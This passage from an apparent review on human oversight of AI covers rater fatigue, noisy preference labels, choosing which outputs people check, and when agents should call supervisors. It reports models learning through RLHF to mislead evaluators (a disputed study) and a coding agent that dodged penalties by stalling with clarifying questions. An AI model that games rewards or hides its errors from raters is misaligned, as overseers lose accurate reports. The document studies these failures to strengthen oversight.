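If attention varies between pairs, the differences in reward around a loop of comparisons may not add up to zero, as in the example with A, B and C. Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. With ties and rarely compared pairs removed, the dataset contained 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

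Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single reward scale was correct and only chance produced cycles. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This is evidence that no single scale fits these votes exactly, though one still fits them very well.

Uneven attention is only one possible cause of a cycle. The votes combine many people and many kinds of request, so a cycle can appear even if no one overlooked anything. If one pair of models was compared mostly on coding questions and another mostly on poetry, the results might not form a consistent ranking, because models have different strengths. The platform also chose which models to compare.

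The share of cycles was highest for coding requests, at 8.1% compared with the 4.5% expected by chance, and Xing notes that code is hard to evaluate. But this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.088), and there was no excess for mathematics, where answers can also take a lot of effort to check. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each model, the overall result weakened to p = 0.06.

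### Preference labels over time

Researchers have published little direct evidence on how the quality of preference labels changes as raters tire or models improve. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) says that the available datasets often include timestamps but rarely record breaks, workload or time on task. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) says it is unclear how much the quality of preference labels affects the performance of models trained on them.

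Even without measuring fatigue, researchers can test how consistent people's judgments are by asking them to judge the same answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% for pairs where they had originally called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If people reach their usual verdict with the same probability each time, and ties are ignored, 68% agreement means they reach it about 80% of the time. Judgments are therefore quite noisy even before any loss of attention, so a study of fatigue would need many repeated comparisons.

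*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a small study of a different task, found little change within a batch of work. Two people labelled passages from research papers, with 80 hidden repeats each. One labelled 61 of the repeats the same way both times, and the other 67. After the early items in a batch, neither became steadily more or less likely to call a passage annoying. But one of them called 5.6% of one group of papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. Standards may therefore shift between sessions even when they hold steady within one.

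Abdulmumin and colleagues found a similar pattern in tweets labeled by students. The students disagreed mostly about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, and more so in the later batches. Tweet length made almost no difference. Agreement over the whole project was 0.76, which is excellent by the usual standard, but it fell to 0.60 in the last batch. Anyone looking for fatigue in preference data should report agreement by batch, because an overall figure can hide such a drop.

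### From careless approvals to easily approved outputs

Missed errors could do lasting damage if a model learns to produce outputs that people approve without much scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve an agent's work because it sounds fluent, and the developer counts these approvals as successes. Training would then favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which make it even harder for users to judge the work.

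| Step in the loop | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People miss more errors or check less as errors become rare | Good evidence for misses in visual search, weaker evidence for reduced checking of AI |
| Developers train models on people's approvals | Documented by the companies that do it |
| Missed errors pass into the trained model | Measured for classifiers of blood cells |
| Training on approval produces outputs whose errors are harder to see | One direct experiment, which is disputed |
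| People check those outputs less carefully | Conjecture |
| The cycle repeats and gets worse | Conjecture |

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe the disputed experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs, and rewarded them for outputs that people were likely to approve. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Participants then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

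| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' outputs were barely more correct after training, but people approved more of them. The participants kept trying, since they used the full three minutes on questions before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). The results are therefore about errors that became harder to see, and they don't support the idea that such outputs make people careless.

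Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs in the training code may explain much of the effect, because they made the setup unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people. But given the corrected result, it is very uncertain how large the effect is and how often it arises in ordinary training.

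Models can learn to avoid criticism without doing better work, and this has already happened in a product in use. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer, their coding agent, had started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. They noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Their measures of progress include how often users keep the agent's edits and how often users send dissatisfied replies. Both measures would also improve if users became less careful, so a company that relies on them needs a separate check on whether the code is right.

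A closer parallel is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. Sharma and colleagues (cited in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk) found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in preference data distorts the reward and then changes the model's behaviour. A bias towards answers that merely look finished could spread in the same way.

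Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show with a simple calculation how a small bias can grow. Their figures can be applied to careless raters.

1. Two answers are equally good, but one is smoother. Careful raters choose each half the time, while careless raters choose the smoother one 65% of the time.
2. If 20% of the judgements are careless, the smoother answer wins 53% of all comparisons.
3. A reward model that fits this figure gives the smoother answer an advantage of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.
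4. In theory, training multiplies the odds of the smoother answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3, and an answer that the model originally gave half the time now appears 77% of the time.

Collecting more labels wouldn't remove this bias, because careless raters tend to err in the same direction. The calculation is for a perfectly optimised model, and real training will usually fall short of that.

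Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk developed this argument for a different, untested hypothesis. They propose that raters under sustained stress, for example from reading disturbing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They predict that this preference will grow with exposure and will affect models most on requests about distress or loneliness. Testing whether it grows with exposure would require companies' records of what each rater had seen. The hypothesis concerns emotional strain, so even a positive result wouldn't show that rare errors have the same effect.

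A developer could test the approval loop more directly by training two copies of a model, one on approvals from early in people's sessions and the other on approvals from late in them. Fresh reviewers who didn't know which copy they were judging would look for errors while researchers recorded how long they spent and what they opened. If the loop is real, reviewers should check the outputs of the copy trained on late approvals less and miss more of the errors in them.

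## Choosing which outputs a person should judge

Developers can rarely have people judge every output, so they need a way to choose which ones people see. For the batch of 10,000 outputs in which 100 are wrong, a developer might have a query budget of 500 judgements. The outputs are finished and can wait in a queue, so nobody has to decide when to interrupt a running agent.

With fixed-interval querying, the rater judges every twentieth output and sees about 5 errors. A random sample of 500 also contains 5 errors on average, usually between 3 and 7. The two methods work equally well unless the outputs arrive in a regular pattern. For example, if an automated job produced every twentieth output, fixed-interval querying would show the rater either only that job's outputs or none of them.

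With uncertainty sampling, a model predicts the verdict on each output, and people judge the 500 it is least sure about. If these contained 60 of the 100 errors, people would see errors in 12% of the outputs they judge instead of 1%, for the same number of judgements. The figure of 60 is invented, and the real one would depend on how well the model's uncertainty matches its mistakes.

### Measuring uncertainty

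The simplest measure is the entropy of the predicted label. If the model gives one of two labels a probability of q, the entropy in bits is

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

Entropy is 1 bit when q is 50%, 0.47 when q is 90% and 0.08 when q is 99%. When errors are rare, a model seldom puts the chance of an error above 50%. Below that point, entropy rises with the chance of an error, so sorting outputs by either one gives the same order.

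High entropy can have two causes. The model may have seen too few similar examples. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more labels will help reduce it. Or the question may have no settled answer, as when two answers are equally good and raters split evenly between them. More labels won't reduce this second kind, called aleatoric uncertainty. Entropy does not distinguish between the two, so a developer who relies on it may keep asking people to judge near-ties.

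Disagreement between reward models helps to identify the outputs a person should judge. The developer trains several models on the same judgements, each from a different random starting point. The models tend to agree on an output when the data settle how it should be scored, and to differ otherwise. The developer can measure their disagreement as the gap between the highest and lowest predictions, or as the expected information gain, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

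| Predictions of three models that a rater will prefer A | Entropy of the average | Gap | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy ranks the first two pairs equally. The models agree that the first is a toss-up, so judging it would teach them little, whereas judging the second would show which model is closer to the truth. All three measures rank the third pair at or near the bottom, even if raters would prefer B and the models are all wrong, as can happen when they learn from the same data.

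### Choosing comparisons with DUO

*DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a selection method based on this kind of disagreement. The name stands for diverse, uncertain and on-policy, which means typical of how the agent behaves now. The agents are simulated robots, and a teacher compares short clips of their movements.

1. The program favours recordings that resemble the agent's current behaviour. For each stored recording, it adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the current agent would give to the recorded actions. It samples only recordings with above-average totals, cuts them into clips and pairs the clips at random.
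2. Three reward models predict which clip in each pair the teacher will prefer. The program discards pairs where all three favour the same clip, then keeps those with the widest gap between predictions. A pair with predictions of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 has a gap of 0.5 and stays in the running. One with 0.55, 0.7 and 0.99 drops out despite its gap of 0.44.
3. For each remaining pair, the program calculates the difference in predicted reward at every moment of the two clips. It groups pairs with similar patterns and keeps the most typical pair from each group, so that the teacher doesn't answer nearly the same question twice.
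4. The teacher judges these pairs, the reward models learn from the answers, and the agent learns from the reward models.

In the main experiments, the teacher was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Feng and colleagues compared DUO with five earlier methods on seven movement tasks, with budgets of 200 to 10,000 comparisons and five runs per task. DUO did best on five tasks and slightly worse than another method, QPA, on a sixth. On the seventh, opening a door, all the methods reached about the same level, but DUO needed only about 2,760 comparisons while the others used nearly their whole budget.

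Some of this advantage may come from timing. Removing similar pairs left fewer questions in each round, so DUO spread its question budget over a longer period of training. When the researchers spread out the other methods' questions in the same way on one walking task, all of them improved, though DUO stayed ahead. Removing any one of the three filters made DUO perform worse.

Feng and colleagues then tested DUO with five kinds of simulated irrational teacher. On the hardest walking task, DUO beat almost every rival with four of them. With the fifth, which gave a wrong answer with a certain probability, it did slightly worse than QPA. That teacher most resembles an inattentive rater, although a tiring person would be a harder test because they would make mistakes more often as training went on.

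Only one real person took part, teaching a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. This person already knew the task and answered 150 questions each for DUO and PEBBLE, the older method that DUO builds on. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. Because the test involved only one teacher and one task, it is closer to a demonstration than an experiment.

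### Several unreliable raters

DUO learns from one teacher at a time. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) combined uncertainty sampling with feedback from four simulated trainers, who judged correctly 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The program isn't given these figures, so it estimates them from the feedback.

If a trainer is right with probability C, their approval multiplies the odds that an action is the best one by C/(1 − C), and their disapproval divides the odds by the same amount. For the four trainers, the multipliers are 9, 4, 1.5 and 0.43. The last is below 1, so that trainer's approval counts against the action. If the most accurate trainer disapproves of an action and the other three approve, a majority vote would accept it, but the combined multiplier is 4 × 1.5 × 0.43 ÷ 9, or about 0.29, which is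 evidence of 3.5 to 1 against the action.

After each attempt at the task, the program asks about the actions with the highest entropy. Ordinary entropy peaks at a probability of 50%, which is the wrong place when the agent has more than two options. With N possible actions, an agent that knows nothing gives each a probability of 1/N. Erskine and colleagues therefore convert the probability p that an action is best into

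p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/(N − 1))

and take the entropy of p′. With four actions, a p of 25% becomes a p′ of 50% and gets the maximum score of 1 bit.

In the most realistic test, the agent chose insulin doses for simulated people with type 1 diabetes. The agent also received a reward from the simulator, so it could learn without human feedback. The table gives the percentage of time each virtual patient's blood glucose stayed in the healthy range during training.

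| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all. Asking random questions added 13 to 24 percentage points, and choosing the questions by uncertainty added another 5 to 8. In simple games, choosing by uncertainty did much better than asking at random only where the agent had to pass through particular squares to succeed. Erskine and colleagues suggest that when many routes lead to the goal, the agent's uncertainty about which is best may not matter much.

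The simulated trainers were equally reliable on every question. Liu and colleagues note that many methods for choosing which annotator to ask similarly assume that an annotator's expertise is the same in every context. But real raters may be least reliable on the questions the model is uncertain about.

### How often random selection does as well

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) concluded that uncertainty-based selection often seems to work better than random selection. More recent results are less encouraging, especially when people provide the labels.

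In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested three rules for choosing which comparisons to label, using 12 simulated control tasks and a budget of 60 comparisons. A program supplied the labels and got roughly 5–15% of them wrong. They tried the rules with five methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Choosing comparisons by information gain did at least as well as random choice with all five methods. Choosing them by entropy or disagreement didn't beat random choice with either of the two best-performing methods.

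Zhou and Biyik also used preference labels from a crowd of real people. This time, no method did better with questions selected for information gain than with questions selected at random. The researchers suspect that members of the crowd wanted different things, which a model of a single set of preferences can't capture. The model would treat such disagreement as noise, and asking more questions would not remove it.

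Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Random Is Hard to Beat*) found little or no benefit from uncertainty-based selection for language models. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, helpful or good at following instructions, using AI judges instead of human raters. Compared with random selection, uncertainty-based selection did not consistently increase how often the judges preferred the trained model's answers, and each round of selecting and training took about 20 times as long. On the harmlessness task, however, random selection sometimes caused the weakest model's scores on general ability tests to collapse, and uncertainty-based selection avoided this.

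Oh and colleagues tested a method that only partly samples by uncertainty. It first picks the prompts on which the model's answers have the highest entropy, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in quality, which are the pairs whose outcome the model can predict most easily. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about one popular method, but it doesn't rule out benefits from sending people outputs that are probably wrong. There is much more to gain from choosing outputs carefully when only 1% of the outputs in a batch are wrong than when most pairs contain something to learn.

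### Raising the share of errors that people see

Raising the error rate from 1% to 12% should weaken the prevalence effect. In the detection model used earlier, a rater with d′ = 2 who wants to be right as often as possible misses 90% of errors when 1% of outputs are wrong and 50% when 12% are. This rater would catch about 30 of the 60 errors among the uncertain outputs and, in random samples with 5 errors each, about one error for every two samples.

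No published study appears to have tested whether people catch a larger share of errors when outputs are chosen by uncertainty. Laboratory experiments support the general idea that people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. Drivers studied by Kosovicheva and colleagues missed a much smaller share of hazards at 10% prevalence than at 1%. But errors at 12% are still fairly rare. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people had a hit rate, corrected for false alarms, of 40% when targets appeared in 10% of displays and 58% when they appeared in half.

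The nearest test with professionals comes from breast cancer screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a study of old mammograms from 379 women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years and 379 who stayed healthy. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy ones. Three radiologists then read the same images in a list where half the women had cancer, without knowing the proportion. They recalled 81% of the women with cancer and 33% of the healthy ones.

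Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to recall. A lower threshold can't be the whole explanation, because d′ also fell, from about 2.4 to 1.3 by the standard formulas. This may be because the radiologists in the study had no earlier images or medical histories to consult. They also had no real patients to worry about. Evans and colleagues, who found a similar difference in misses, argued that motivation was an unlikely cause of it because people should try harder with real patients than in an experiment.

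A closer example of the selection problem is hospitals' use of AI to decide which scans need a radiologist's attention. According to the meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, this triage barely changed the number of cancers found and reduced recalls by 11%. But each study set its threshold to keep detection at its previous level, and many low-risk scans got less than the usual reading, or none. The totals can't show whether radiologists became better at finding cancer in the scans they did read.

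Developers should probably hide the model's uncertainty from the rater. When radiologists in a study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues could see an AI system's scores, they missed 39 cancers they had found without the scores and found 16 they had missed without them. Their false alarms fell by more than half, so the scores were useful overall. But a judgment that relies on the model's opinion is less useful for finding the model's mistakes. Showing uncertainty can also distort what people give feedback on, as seems to have happened with the Tetris trainers in a study by Li and colleagues.

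### Harder questions and noisier labels

Outputs that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, which could cancel the benefit of seeing more errors. When 12% of outputs contain errors, the rater in the detection model misses 50% of those errors if d′ is 2, 72% if it is 1.5, and 93% if it is 1. Missing 93% is slightly worse than the 90% that a rater with d′ = 2 misses when 1% of outputs contain errors.

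There is some evidence that close calls produce noisier labels. In the repeat-judgement experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people were less consistent on pairs where they had called one answer only slightly better.

A noisy label may not be informative enough to justify using part of the query budget. The table shows how much one judgement reduces the developer's uncertainty about whether an output is actually wrong, given what the model already predicts.

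| Output | Model's confidence in its prediction | Chance that the rater is right | Information from one judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 90% | 0.12 bits |
| Unfamiliar to the model, clear to the rater | 50% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Unfamiliar to the model, hard for the rater | 50% | 60% | 0.03 bits |

The second output is by far the best to ask about. The third is a worse choice than the familiar one, even though the model is completely unsure about it. A judgement on an output where the model is at 50% is more useful than one on the familiar output only if the rater is right at least 70% of the time.

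Feng and colleagues point out that entropy tends to select comparisons that burden the teacher, which is a practical reason to prefer disagreement or information gain. They say that entropy and disagreement perform about equally well with simulated teachers, but their simulated teachers couldn't feel that burden. Developers could also give difficult outputs to specialists, allow more time for them or collect several judgements of each, but every extra judgement uses some of the budget. The choice of outputs also changes how much it costs to reward careful work (see the section on pay).

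### Errors the model is sure about

In the example, 40 of the 100 errors are among the 9,500 outputs that uncertainty sampling never shows to a rater, because the model is confident about them. Labels on the other 500 outputs may do nothing to correct these errors. Some training methods make the problem worse by using the model's own prediction as the label whenever it is confident, which adds these errors to the training data as correct answers.

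Only checks that ignore the model's confidence can be relied on to find them. The chance that n random checks of the remaining outputs include at least one of the 40 errors is about

1 − (1 − 40/9,500)ⁿ

This reaches 95% when n is about 710. The exact number is nearer 685, because the rater never checks the same output twice. Both figures exceed the whole query budget, and they hold only if the rater recognises the error on sight. If raters missed half of these errors, the formula would give about 1,420 checks.

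Medicine has a similar problem. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* points out that when AI sorts brain scans by urgency, the abnormal scans it wrongly clears go to the back of the queue. The two studies it examined didn't make clear how long those patients waited or whether the delay harmed them. A radiologist eventually reads those scans, whereas a person may never see an AI output outside the selected 500.

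The number of errors a developer would overlook depends on how well the model signals doubt. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this for factual questions with a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate would be 0% for a model that always declined to answer rather than guess, and 100% for one that always guessed.

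A very capable model can still guess often. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the top-ranked model overall in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it gets 79% of the questions right, and its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, is 67. That implies wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, or more than half of those it didn't get right. This share, called the hallucination rate, is lowest for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, so a model doesn't have to know much to avoid guessing.

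Models have improved since Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. But a developer who sent people only the questions on which Claude Fable 5.2 expressed doubt would still miss many of its errors.

These figures apply less to a developer who can see the probabilities behind an answer. A model may state a wrong date without hedging after giving it only a 40% chance, and that developer could still send the answer to a rater. The test also covers factual recall but not, for instance, whether a program will work. Developers therefore need to check their own model's confident outputs to find out how many are wrong.

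### Random checks and weighting

Selection also distorts any statistics calculated from the labels. The rater finds errors in up to 12% of the selected outputs, although only 1% of the whole batch is wrong. If better selection put 80 errors among the 500 outputs, the apparent error rate would rise to 16% without any change in the AI's work. A reward model trained on these labels alone would also predict far too many errors.

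The standard correction is to weight each judged output by the inverse of its probability of selection. Suppose the developer picks 400 of the 500 most uncertain outputs at random, and 100 of the other 9,500. Each output in the first group had an 80% chance of selection, so it gets a weight of 1.25. Each one in the second group had a 1 in 95 chance, so it gets a weight of 95 and represents itself and 94 unchecked outputs. On average, the weighted number of errors is 60 from the first group and 40 from the second, which adds up to the true total of 100.

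The correction fails if some outputs have no chance of being selected. When the developer always takes the 500 most uncertain outputs, the other 9,500 are never selected, and no weight can make up for their missing labels. The table compares four ways of using the budget, assuming that the rater makes no mistakes. The last column gives the standard deviation of the estimated number of errors in the batch.

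| How the developer spends 500 checks | Errors the rater sees | Chance of seeing at least one confident error | Typical error in the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 5 | 87% | 43 |
| The 500 most uncertain | 60 | 0% | No valid estimate |
| 400 from the most uncertain, 100 from the rest | 48 | 35% | 61 |
| 100 from the most uncertain, 400 from the rest | 14 | 82% | 33 |

The best split depends on what the labels are for. A developer who wants examples of errors for training should spend most of the budget on uncertain outputs. The third plan does this and still finds 80% of the errors that pure uncertainty sampling would find. It estimates the total poorly for any single batch, because one confident error adds 95 to the estimate. But random checks accumulate across batches, and if later batches are similar, the developer has about a 95% chance of finding a confident error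 within seven of them. The fourth plan measures the error rate better than a purely random sample does.

Weighting corrects for which outputs the developer chose, but not for the rater's mistakes. A rater who rejects 1% of correct outputs would raise the estimated number of errors by about 99 under any of the three plans that allow an estimate. Large weights are also risky in training, where one mistaken label in the second group would count as much as 76 labels in the first. Someone should recheck every rejection among the randomly chosen outputs. Under the third plan, there would be only one or two such rejections per batch.

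The random checks should go unmarked into the same queue as the uncertain outputs. If they had their own queue, only 0.4% of its outputs would be wrong, and raters would probably miss even more errors than usual. In the mixed queue about 10% are wrong, so raters have more reason to keep looking, as long as they can't tell which outputs had high model confidence.

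## When to interrupt a supervisor, and how often

A running agent often needs an answer right away, unlike a finished output, which can wait in a queue until a rater is ready. The agent's question may reach someone in the middle of other work, so developers have to choose when to ask each question and decide how many one person can answer well.

If supervisors decide when to step in, they have to watch the agent constantly for signs that something is wrong, and one person can't do that for a dozen agents. Software can instead call the supervisor when it detects a need for help. Robotics researchers have worked out several ways of doing this.

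### Calling for help when lost or likely to fail

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that learns by imitating a person and calls that person in for the parts it can't handle. In the main task, a simulated robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a peg.

1. A person steers the robot through some complete runs, 30 in the ring task. The robot's program learns to predict what the person would do in each situation.
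2. The developer trains several copies of the program, each on a different random sample of the person's actions. The novelty of a situation is how much the copies' proposed actions vary, a measure much like the disagreement between reward models.
3. Another model estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from its current position, giving less weight to successes that are further off. Risk is 1 minus this estimate. It can be high in familiar but delicate situations, such as when the ring is wedged against the peg.
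4. The supervisor sets a target for the share of time steps on which the robot may call for help. If the target is 1%, the program sets the novelty threshold at the 99th percentile of the values the robot has met so far, and does the same for risk. The robot calls when either value exceeds its threshold.
5. The person takes the controls. The robot resumes only when its own proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median of the values it has met.
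6. After each run, the program learns from the person's new actions.

The robot's thresholds for calling a person and for resuming work on its own are far apart so that it doesn't call again moments after the person has left. One long takeover disturbs people less than several short ones.

The target applies to novelty and risk separately, so the robot can call the supervisor more often than they expect. In the ring task, with a target of 1%, novelty prompted calls on 1.15% of time steps and risk on 0.79%, which together is almost twice the target.

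A percentile also fixes how often the robot calls, however much help it needs. If the developer keeps recalculating the thresholds as the robot improves, the riskiest 1% of moments will eventually include many that would have gone well anyway. The supervisor would then get as many calls as before, but few would be necessary. Hoque and colleagues suggest setting a lower target once training is over, which would reduce this problem.

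The table compares ThriftyDAgger with three earlier methods on the ring task. The middle columns are averages for successful training runs.

| Method | What prompts a takeover | Takeovers per run | Human actions per run | Later successes without help, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The person's own judgement | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
| SafeDAgger | A large predicted difference between the robot's action and the person's | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 |
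| LazyDAgger | The same, with a stricter rule for resuming | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best robot with the fewest interruptions, but the person also performed more than twice as many actions per run as with any other method. The extra examples may explain some of its lead, but probably not all of it, because a version without the novelty measure received 35.1 human actions per run and succeeded only 49 times.

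### Three robots and a card game

Hoque and colleagues then asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots at once. With the methods that call for help, participants played a memory game with cards until a robot needed them. With HG-DAgger, they watched the robots the whole time instead.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks the robots completed | Pairs of cards found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
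| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than when people did nothing but watch them. Participants also reported less frustration and mental effort with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than when they had to watch all three robots or use SafeDAgger, which kept interrupting the game.

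This is good evidence that well-timed calls can work better than constant watching over a short period. But each session lasted only 350 time steps, so the study can't show whether people would still answer calls carefully after several weeks. It also didn't test robots that called at fixed intervals.

### Asking a distracted teacher

A robot that learns partly by trial and error also needs a rule for what to do when nobody is watching. In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz give the example of a robot that puts away dishes, which may leave broken glass everywhere if it tries new movements in an empty kitchen. Their algorithm, AMPS (Attention-Modified Policy Shaping), makes the robot try new actions more often when someone is watching and, when it is alone, prefer actions that person has already approved.

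In AMPS, the teacher decides when to watch. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) lets the robot ask for the teacher's attention if it has taken a minimum number of actions since its last request and no action available in the current situation has received more approvals than disapprovals.

The robot treats each piece of feedback as 90% likely to be right, and combines approvals the same way as Erskine and colleagues' program. An action with one more approval than disapprovals is therefore 90% likely to be good, and one with a lead of two is 98.8% likely. The robot stops asking about a situation once any action in it has a lead of one, so a single careless approval can end the questions while the robot keeps making a mistake. Requiring a lead of two would make this less likely, but the teacher would have to answer more questions.

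In a simulation, the robot learned to sort four cups by colour, with a program acting as the teacher. Active AMPS requested feedback on an average of 18.7 actions, compared with 184.7 for a version that requested it after every two unsupervised actions. Active AMPS still earned 11% more reward over the whole of training.

The researchers next tried three versions on 12 people and a real robot. Participants copied out lists of words at another table and went over to the robot to give feedback. Each version ran for 12 actions, which took about 15 minutes.

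| Who chose the moment | Actions that received feedback | Words copied |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher (AMPS) | 5.8 | 77 |
| A fixed schedule, every third action | 4.0 | 120 |
| The robot, when it had no approved action (Active AMPS) | 3.0 | 136 |

All the differences in the table between Active AMPS and the other versions were statistically significant. With Active AMPS, people gave 25% less feedback and copied 13% more words than with the fixed schedule. The researchers found no significant difference in how much the robots learned or how annoying people found them, but 12 actions are too few to reveal much about either.

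This experiment directly compared uncertainty-triggered and fixed-interval querying with real people, and the results favoured the trigger. However, the researchers had already trained the robot to a stage where Active AMPS was starting to query less often than the fixed schedule. Earlier in training, the two methods would have queried equally often. The experiment therefore shows that a trigger can avoid unnecessary queries, but not that it gets better information from the same number of queries.

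### Asking when learning stalls

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025) describes SPARQ, a method in which a robot asks for help when its performance gets markedly worse or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. After each question, the robot has to wait before it can ask again, and it can't ask any more questions once its query budget runs out.

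They tested SPARQ on a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube. A program supplied the right action whenever the robot asked.

| When the robot asked | Success rate | Share of the query budget used | Return after subtracting the cost of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

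SPARQ performed as well as constant feedback with about half the questions. Asking at random did too, with slightly fewer questions than SPARQ and a higher return. Muraleedharan and Anamika explain that the task was so simple that help was about equally useful at any moment. They argue that SPARQ's steadier rate of questions would avoid bursts that tire people, but the experiment doesn't test this because the feedback came from a program, which can't get tired.

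| Method | When the agent asks | What limits the questions | Who answered in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | The situation is unfamiliar or failure is likely | A target share of time steps | People |
| Active AMPS | No action in this situation has net approval | A minimum gap between requests | A program, then 12 people |
| SPARQ | Progress has stalled or reversed | A budget and a waiting period | A program |

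ThriftyDAgger and Active AMPS can trigger a request for help before the agent acts. SPARQ can do so only after poor results, but it could detect that an agent is failing even when the agent is confident, which a trigger based on uncertainty would miss. SPARQ also needs a running measure of progress. The distance between a gripper and a cube provides one, but there may be no equivalent for an agent writing a report.

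An agent that waits for visible trouble before calling its supervisor can call far too late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between error and failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but the agents almost always ignored it. A second program that looked for such contradictions could call the supervisor much sooner.

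Earlier errors can also warn of later ones. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) found that errors by AI agents tend to cluster. In two collections of agent records, models that took recent errors into account predicted later errors better than models that didn't.

Suppose an agent normally makes an error on 1% of steps. Each error adds 4 percentage points to that rate, and the addition halves every ten steps. The rate is 5% just after an error, 3% after ten steps, and 2% after twenty. A supervisor called in after the error would have good reason to stay for a while, and could use the falling rate to decide when to leave. Yan and colleagues turned this idea into a policy that also weighs the burden of supervision and of each handover, but they tested it only on synthetic data. They also assumed that the supervisor learns of each error promptly, which is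 often the hardest part of supervision.

### The cost of coming back to a task

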